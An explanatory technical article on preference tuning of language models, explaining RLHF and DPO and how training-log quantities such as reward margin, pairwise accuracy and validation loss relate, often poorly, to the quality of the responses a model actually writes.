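# What training-time metrics reveal and conceal about preference tuning

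## How preference tuning works and what a training run records

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of a language model. A person or another AI model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards responses like the ones picked. The release of ChatGPT made one form of the technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), widely known. According to the online textbook RLHF Book, preference tuning now comes after training on example answers, which teaches the format of question and answer, and is often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Preference tuning mostly affects style and qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify.

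During a training run, engineers monitor a handful of curves. They need to know which text the software computed the curves from to interpret them, and that depends on the training method.

### Next-token prediction and the likelihood of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature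 of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

The same machinery can score text that already exists. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, one per token, and Heintz (2026) accordingly treats predicting the next token and assigning a probability to a text as two equivalent views of a language model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

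$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. The model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is usually called the policy and is written $\pi$. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

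A token with probability 0.44 contributes about −0.82 nats to a response's log-likelihood. A response of 100 such tokens has a log-likelihood of −82 nats, or a probability of roughly $10^{-36}$. Even a typical response is therefore extremely improbable as an exact string, and long responses nearly always have lower log-likelihoods than short ones. The probability of one particular refusal is a poor guide to how often the model refuses, since the model could phrase a refusal in millions of other ways.

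### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A model trained only on web text continues its prompt, often without answering the question. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by raising the log-likelihood of example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts.

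Each item of preference-tuning data is a prompt with a chosen response, written $y_w$, and a rejected response, $y_l$. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, give an example adapted from a public dataset, in which someone asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen response is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected response says garlic may be one of the best natural antibiotics and would presumably help. The label records which response the annotator chose but not why, so the annotator may have preferred the first response for its caution, its brevity or its joke.

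Pairs can come from people or from models. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine responses to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed a good share of the labels. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B).

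### The reinforcement-learning route

RLHF first turns the pairs into a scoring function. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the final layer, which would normally produce token scores, with one that outputs a scalar. To connect scores with comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

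where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores imply even odds. A lead of 1 implies that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2.2 implies about 90%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

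Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the formula was developed around matches between players, and that its success with language models needs explaining because annotators compare only a sparse sample of the possible responses. The formula also uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its output. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

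The policy then trains against the reward model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises the average over prompts of

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which preference tuning starts, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

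$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text unlike any used to fit the reward model, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

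At each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The reference model computes the log-likelihood of the same responses, and the software subtracts $\beta$ times the gap between the two models' log-likelihoods from each score. An algorithm then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. A simpler alternative called RLOO writes several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Neither algorithm needs human labels during this stage. InstructGPT's PPO stage, for example, used 31,000 prompts and no new comparisons.

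### Direct preference optimisation and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective above. Divide that objective by $\beta$ and flip its sign, and the task becomes to minimise, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

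Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself. It keeps the reference model's probabilities and tilts them by reward, so that with $\beta = 0.1$ a response scoring 0.1 higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

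Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this quantity in place of $r$:

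$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends that users of the company's training service start with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose that later in the run, the log-probability of one pair's chosen response has risen from −120 to −118 nats and that of its rejected response has fallen from −130 to −138. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.8. The reward margin, the chosen reward minus the rejected one, is 1.0, and the loss on this pair has fallen to 0.313.

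The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 for the pair just described, and 0.73 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

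The derivation's equation between reward and log-ratio holds for the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The implicit reward of a policy halfway through training is the result of applying the same formula, and it need not equal the reward in the derivation. Preference data also never compare responses across prompts, so they cannot determine any reward term that depends only on the prompt. An implicit reward of +0.2 on one prompt and −0.3 on another therefore does not show that the model handles the first prompt better.

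### Fixed responses and the model's own samples

In a DPO run, the software feeds the policy a response from the dataset and computes the probability of each token given the true tokens before it. The policy doesn't generate any text. This method is called teacher forcing, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe it as always giving the model the correct history, regardless of what it would have predicted. In free generation, the history is the model's own output, so an odd token early on changes the context for everything after it, and the text may become unlike any response in the dataset.

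Ouyang and colleagues found that their models began to overfit after one pass through the SFT demonstrations, as measured by validation loss, a teacher-forced score on held-out responses. They trained for 16 passes anyway because reward model scores and human ratings of the models' own responses kept improving.

Training data are on-policy when the current model produced the responses, and off-policy when an earlier version of the model, another model, or a person did. RLHF generates new responses during training, so its data are on-policy or close to it. PPO often makes several updates on one batch, so the samples are slightly out of date by the last update. DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model, but their dialogue experiments used public data whose responses came from an unknown model. To bring the reference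 model closer to the data, they first fine-tuned it on the chosen responses. Even pairs sampled from the reference model become increasingly off-policy as training moves the policy away from it.

It is unsettled how much it matters whether the model being trained wrote the responses in its preference data. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 project, in late 2024, found it important to include such responses, whereas the later work behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 supports the view that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than who wrote them. Either way, an off-policy dataset limits what the training log can show, because a margin computed on text the model would almost never write describes outputs that users will almost never see.

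### The quantities in the log

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, is a convenient guide to what engineers see. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists the metrics of a DPO run, and Thinking Machines logs nearly the same set. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* and *RLOO Trainer* list the metrics for reinforcement learning.

| Run | Quantity | Definition | Text it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
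| DPO | Loss | Average of $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ | Fixed pairs |
| DPO | Chosen and rejected rewards | $\beta$ times the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's | Fixed pairs |
| DPO | Reward margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Fixed pairs |
| DPO | Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Fixed pairs |
| DPO | Chosen and rejected log-likelihoods | The policy's log-likelihoods alone, without the reference model | Fixed pairs |
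| DPO | Entropy | Average spread of the next-token distribution | Fixed pairs |
| RL | Reward | Average score from the reward model | The policy's own samples |
| RL | KL divergence | Average log-ratio between policy and reference model | The policy's own samples |
| RL | Penalised reward | Reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence | The policy's own samples |
| RL | Response length | Average number of tokens, often with the share of responses that hit the limit | The policy's own samples |
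| RL | Entropy | Average spread of the next-token distribution, or an estimate of it | The policy's own samples |

Fitting a reward model also produces a log of the loss and pairwise accuracy on fixed pairs. An engineer can check for memorisation by computing any of the DPO quantities on held-out pairs as well as training pairs, but the model being trained still did not generate the responses in either set.

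Several of these names have more than one meaning. In a DPO log, "reward" is the implicit reward, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on a given response. In a reinforcement-learning log, it is the score a separate model gives to a response the policy has just written. Even among reinforcement-learning logs, the curve that Hugging Face labels `reward` in RLOO leaves out the KL penalty, while `rlhf_reward` in PPO includes it. PPO runs also log two KL figures, one comparing the policy with the reference model and the other comparing it with itself one update earlier. The second can stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy ends very far from where it began.

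Log-likelihoods need similar care. Lambert notes that the DPO loss sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, but Hugging Face describes the logged figure as an average log-probability for the tokens, which could mean either a per-token average or a sum averaged over responses. For a 200-token response, the two differ by a factor of 200. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, over the dataset's responses in a DPO run and over the policy's own responses in a reinforcement-learning run. Only a fall in the reinforcement-learning figure directly indicates that the model's output is becoming more uniform.

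KL divergence is missing from the DPO list. By definition it is an average over the policy's own responses, and a DPO run has none. The penalty enters the loss through $\beta$, but nothing in the standard log shows how far the policy has actually travelled. To find out, Rafailov and colleagues had to add a measurement of their own. In an experiment on film reviews they paused every 100 training steps, generated responses to test prompts, and recorded the average reward and the KL divergence, over 22 runs in all. (Estimating KL divergence from samples has difficulties of its own.)

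Hugging Face tells PPO users that the penalised reward "should keep going up" if training is working, and Thinking Machines says the DPO loss should decrease. Both checks are useful for catching a broken run, such as one with a faulty learning rate or swapped labels. They show whether the optimiser is succeeding at its objective. In DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses can widen even while the chosen response becomes less likely.

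### Success as behaviour

Preference tuning aims to improve what a model writes when it generates freely on prompts that were not in the training data, so measuring its success means sampling responses and judging them. Rafailov and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge. Their DPO model beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time at a temperature of zero, against 57% for PPO. At high temperatures, the PPO model could fall back to the level of the untuned base model, even though its weights and training log were the same at every temperature.

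Judgements of behaviour are imperfect measurements too. Given a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues switched to one that also asked about conciseness. People then agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other, which was only 65% of the time in the comparison involving DPO. Unlike a margin on fixed pairs, though, a win rate is evidence about the model's own text, which is what needs evaluating.

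An overall win rate also combines behaviours that can change separately. Three are important enough to track individually: refusal, honesty and generalisation. Refusal is whether the model declines requests it should decline and answers harmless ones that resemble them. Training labels may favour the wrong behaviour here. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, but prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward model that fitted the training labels perfectly would therefore have been a doubtful guide to refusal.

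Honesty is harder to assess because it depends on whether what a model asserts matches what it in some sense believes. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they could not observe a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information that was not in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its untuned predecessor.

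Tuned behaviour generalises when it carries over to prompts and tasks unlike those in the preference data. InstructGPT's training data were over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about computer code, which was also rare in the data. Ouyang and colleagues learned this by trying such prompts on the finished model. They could have learned little about it from pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, because those comparisons came from the same mostly English pool.

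## Reward margin and pairwise accuracy: what they measure

In a DPO run, the reward margin and pairwise accuracy both come from subtracting the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen response's in each preference pair, so neither curve shows a change that raises or lowers both rewards equally.

### Only a difference enters the loss

Regrouping the terms of the margin shows what cancels:

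$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first inner bracket is the policy's gap, which is how much more log-likelihood the policy gives the chosen response than the rejected one. The second is the reference model's gap, which stays fixed during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* implements the loss in four lines of code, which compute the two gaps, subtract one from the other and apply the logistic loss. Adding the same amount to both of the policy's log-likelihoods leaves its gap unchanged, so the margin and the loss stay the same.

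Suppose β is 0.1 and two runs start from the same reference model but end in different places:

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-likelihood | −100 | −130 | −90 |
| Rejected log-likelihood | −105 | −185 | −145 |
| Gap | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| Margin | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Both runs widened the gap by 50 nats. But compared with the reference model, the chosen response is about 10 trillion times less probable in model A and about 22,000 times more probable in model B. An engineer who plots only the loss, margin and accuracy can't tell the two models apart. The chosen reward, which most libraries log separately, is negative for model A and positive for model B.

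In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem likelihood underdetermination and note that researchers have often reported falls in both likelihoods, as in model A. They trace the problem to the limited set of responses in the data. They show that the DPO loss splits into a term that favours winning responses and a regulariser that ignores the labels and holds the policy near the reference model. Computing the regulariser over every possible response would determine absolute likelihoods as well as differences. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it constrains only the difference.

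Responses outside the pair can matter more than the pair itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample with three possible responses: a good one, a slightly worse one and a terrible one. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.099, 0.001 and 0.90 writes the terrible response nine times out of ten, yet it has a lower DPO loss than the reference model, 0.49 against 0.69 at a β of 0.1.

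### Margins depend on beta, length and software

A margin of 5 means the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has widened by 50 nats if β is 0.1, but by only 10 nats if β is 0.5. Rescoring the model trained with a β of 0.1 using a β of 0.5 would raise its margin to 25 without changing its weights. Engineers often try several values of β, and they can't pick the best of those runs by comparing margins.

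Libraries also differ in how they log rewards. Hugging Face multiplies the log-ratios by β before logging them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), from the NeMo RL training library, logs the unscaled log-ratios and applies β only when computing the loss. Model A's margin would be 5 in Hugging Face's log and 50 in NVIDIA's.

The reward margin depends on response length because log-likelihoods are sums over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.05 nats and lowers that of every token in the rejected one by the same amount. With β at 0.1, a pair of 50-token responses gets a margin of 0.5, and a pair of 500-token responses gets a margin of 5. If the responses differ in length, a margin can appear even when every token in both changes by the same amount. If every token gains 0.05 nats, a 600-token chosen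 response gains 30 nats and a 200-token rejected one gains 10, for a margin of 2.

Both libraries offer a version of the loss that divides by the number of tokens. This removes the direct effect of length, but it puts the margin on a per-token scale, so it can't be compared with margins from the ordinary loss.

Even within one run, a larger margin is only a weak sign of a stronger preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared the margins of DPO-trained Llama 3.2 3B models with differences between quality scores in the UltraFeedback dataset. One variant had access to the true score differences during training. It ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but its margins had a correlation of only 0.34 with those differences.

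### Why the gradient fades

The sigmoid factor that weights each pair's gradient, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, falls from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Once the margin is large, each further unit divides both the factor and the loss by about $e$. A pair like the one in models A and B has almost stopped influencing training. Guo and colleagues point out that if the chosen response has lost likelihood during training, the loss therefore does not push the model to restore it.

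Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) call the sigmoid factor the learning signal in *LSC-DPO*. They tracked it while training Llama 3 8B on two sets of Anthropic's preference data. It started high, declined and then levelled off, and its path depended heavily on β.

The dependence on β follows from the formula, in which the gradient with respect to the gap has size β times the sigmoid factor. At the start of training, the gradient is therefore ten times as large with a β of 0.1 as with a β of 0.01. After the gap has widened by 50 nats, it is 0.0007 for the larger β and 0.0038 for the smaller, so pairs that barely affect training at the larger β still affect it at the smaller one. Qu and colleagues lower β during training whenever the average margin exceeds a target, and their models did better than plain DPO on standard benchmarks of generated text.

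The gradient norm, which many libraries log, measures the overall size of the update signal. It doesn't necessarily shrink when the sigmoid factor does, because it also depends on how sensitive the log-likelihoods are to the network's weights. In Qu and colleagues' plain DPO run, the average norm rose from about 30 in the first 83 steps to about 90 afterwards, although the loss was becoming less sensitive to the margin.

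Fading also makes the average margin a poor summary of the individual pairs. If ten pairs all have a margin of 5, the average loss is 0.0067. If nine have a margin of 6 and the tenth has a margin of −4, the average margin is still 5, but the average loss is 0.40, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth pair. The average margin can rise just because pairs that already have large margins are gaining more.

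### Accuracy relative to the reference model and plain ranking accuracy

A pair counts towards the pairwise accuracy in a DPO log if the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is larger under the policy than under the reference model. It counts towards ranking accuracy if the policy assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the comparison with the reference model as the decision that DPO learns to make. It counts a tie as half correct, so an untrained policy scores 50%. Hugging Face counts a pair only if the chosen response has a strictly higher reward, so the same policy scores 0%.

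The two accuracies can differ on the same pair. Suppose the reference model assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −105 nats and the rejected one −100. Training moves these to −103 and −102. At a β of 0.1 the margin is +0.4, so the pair counts as correct in the logged accuracy. But the policy still assigns the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how far the loss must fall before such a ranking flips. If the reference model prefers the rejected response by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With a β of 0.1, that threshold is 0.474 for an error of 5 nats, which training could reach easily, and 0.0067 for an error of 50 nats. At the lower threshold, the sigmoid factor has dropped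 to about 1% of its starting value, so the pair contributes very little gradient just before its ranking flips. Errors of 50 nats are plausible for long responses, where small differences per token add up.

It's easy to mix the two measures by accident. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for producing video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. But it scores the SFT model by plain likelihood and the DPO model by implicit rewards, so some of the seven-point gain could come from the change of measure. Scoring both models by plain likelihood would have avoided this problem.

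### Ranking accuracy in tuned models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four tuned models scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Length explains some of this. Chosen responses are usually longer, and extra tokens lower a response's log-likelihood. When Chen and colleagues divided the log-likelihoods by length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%. They warn that this version may mean little in practice, because it's unclear how to generate text from length-normalised likelihoods. The scoring rule also lowers their UltraFeedback scores, because a prompt counted as correct only if the model ranked all four of its responses in exactly the right order.

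They then calculated how high ranking accuracy would be if training optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With β at 0.1, a preference shared by 73% of raters adds about 10 nats to the reference model's gap, and one shared by 90% adds about 22. If the reference model is wrong by 30 nats, even perfect training would leave the ranking wrong in both cases. The ideal accuracy therefore depends on β and can be below 100%. For the four models on AlpacaFarm, its median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%, more than 50 points above what the models achieved. These ideal accuracies are probably too high, because the odds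 in the formula become infinite when the raters on a small panel all happen to agree.

Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for five passes over its data to see what DPO does to individual pairs. The loss kept falling, but the model corrected few of the pairs it had initially ranked wrong. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

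I think these results are mainly a reason for caution about the logged accuracy, since a model can score well on it while still assigning many rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones. They are weaker evidence that DPO fails, because its loss rewards widening the gap between the two responses relative to the reference model, regardless of which one the policy makes more likely. The model will also almost never write either response word for word. Chen and colleagues say they don't advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

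Because DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, *FocalPO* (2025) shifts the emphasis of training towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a region where a policy has improved on the reference model's gap but still prefers the rejected response. The gradient fades in this region, which makes it difficult for the policy to leave. They add a constraint that pushes the policy's own gap above zero.

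It is harder to accept Yang and colleagues' further claim that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent when the reference model is wrong by too much. The step from rewards to log-ratios in DPO's derivation holds whichever response the ideal policy prefers, and they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also prefers the rejected response in these cases. The mistaken assumption is that a low DPO loss implies a correct ranking.

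DPO can raise ranking accuracy substantially. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral 8B with DPO on legal preference pairs and scored it by plain summed log-likelihood. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7% on one test set of 373 pairs, and from 56.4% to 91.7% on another of 156 pairs. SFT on the same data reached only 60.3% and 58.3%. The datasets are narrow and their test pairs resemble the training pairs, so the result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' low scores for general-purpose models on broad datasets.

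### When a surface cue can explain the accuracy

High accuracy on either measure shows that the model can separate chosen from rejected responses, but not which feature it uses to do so. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually well-documented example from building models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters that reason in Cantonese. After SFT, 64.5% of the 8B model's responses had an empty reasoning block, the marked section where the model is supposed to work through a problem before answering.

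They used DPO to repair the defect. The SFT models wrote four responses to each prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged them. A composite score combined these judgements with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The best eligible response became the chosen one, provided its final answer was longer than the rejected one's.

The 8B model's accuracy on held-out pairs reached 98.5% at step 100 of 724, and the remaining 86% of the run added only 0.7 points. Accuracy on the training pairs had already reached 100% by step 50, and from then on the gradient fell to zero at some steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the run's steps carried no information.

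This was so easy because the presence or absence of a reasoning block was enough to separate the two responses in 88.1% of the pairs. Assuming the chosen response was nearly always the one with the block, a rule that picked that response and guessed on the other pairs would score about 94%. The model did somewhat better. If the held-out pairs had the same mix, its few errors imply an accuracy of at least 87% on pairs that the block did not separate, so it must also have learned something else.

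That could still have been a surface cue. Because of the length requirement, always picking the longer final answer would score 100% for both model sizes. The 30B model's accuracy levelled off at 92.6%, even though the reasoning block separated only 1.3% of its pairs. The accuracy curve doesn't show how much of this came from length and how much from better reasoning. Engineers can get a baseline by scoring simple rules, such as picking the longer answer, on the held-out pairs before training.

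These margins also need converting to Hugging Face's units. Cheng and colleagues report a final margin of 74.2 for the 30B model, which would be very large in those units. But they trained with NeMo RL and a β of 0.1, so if their version logged rewards as NVIDIA's published code does, the equivalent is about 7.4.

Cheng and colleagues write that both runs "would be reported as successful" based on their training curves, and in one respect the 8B run was. The empty reasoning blocks disappeared from all eight test prompts, and the model's benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in SFT. But the preference for length also reduced compliance with the benchmark's instruction to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and nothing else. Compliance had been 99% before SFT and 70% after it, and DPO reduced it to 10%. On questions about Hong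 Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 responses didn't start with an option letter.

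## Whether margins, accuracy and validation loss predict better responses

The two Cantonese models had good training curves but mixed behaviour, and two runs are too few to show how well the curves predict behaviour in general. To test that, researchers have to train many models, judge the text each one writes, and check whether the models with better metrics also write better responses. Two groups published large comparisons of this kind in October 2026, and both found that metrics computed on fixed preference pairs predicted response quality poorly.

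### Selecting a run by its validation loss

Engineers often train several DPO models with different learning rates and values of β, then keep one. The easiest way to choose is to compare validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, because it requires no generated text and no judge.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested this criterion on five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained 70 DPO models on about 259,000 preference pairs, held out another 1,300 pairs, and ran eleven benchmarks on each model. In four, an AI judge compared chat responses. The other seven, which they call static, had fixed answers or checkable instructions and covered areas such as science and arithmetic.

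At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration led the worst by about 295 Elo points, which implies that it would win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model that DPO started from.

To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardised each benchmark's scores across configurations and averaged them into a single score $Z$. They then measured how much a selection rule loses by its choice, using normalised regret:

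$$\text{Regret}_i = \frac{\max_j Z_j - Z_i}{\max_j Z_j - \min_j Z_j}$$

Here $i$ is the selected configuration, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all configurations at that model size. Regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. If the best has a $Z$ of 1.2, the worst has −1.4 and the selected one has −0.1, the regret is 0.5.

Selecting the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 across all eleven. A random choice would average 0.5 if the configurations were spread evenly between best and worst, so selecting by validation loss was roughly as good as chance.

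Regret depends only on the selected configuration, while rank correlation compares the whole ordering. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Pooled across model sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark scores was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat benchmarks and 0.14 for all benchmarks together.

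Losses, like margins, are not comparable across values of β, which is part of the problem. Comparing them favours larger values of β, but the best overall configuration at every model size used a β of 0.01, the lowest value tested.

Mahadik and colleagues checked for this by comparing learning rates only among runs with the same β. They also tried pairwise accuracy on the training data, which doesn't change when β rescales a margin. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the final score on all eleven benchmarks, counting lower loss as better.

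| Signal | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss, all runs | −0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Final validation loss, same β | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Training accuracy, same β | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
| Benchmark scores after 600 steps | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Holding β fixed helped considerably at 14 billion parameters but not consistently at other sizes. Training accuracy predicted response quality very well for the two smallest models and poorly for the rest. This may be because accuracy mainly tracked the learning rate. The small models did best with high learning rates and the large models with lower ones, so if a higher rate raises training accuracy at every size, high accuracy would indicate a good run only among the small models. Mahadik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they had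 only a few learning rates to compare at each value of β.

Validation loss predicted benchmark scores better in an earlier set of searches, which used a different SFT procedure and tried some higher learning rates. Its average correlation was 0.67 with the static benchmarks but still only 0.16 with the chat benchmarks. This difference may be partly because five of the seven static benchmarks compare the likelihoods of supplied answers, so they score fixed text, as validation loss does, while the chat benchmarks score text that the model wrote. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with static benchmarks nearly disappeared in the main experiment.

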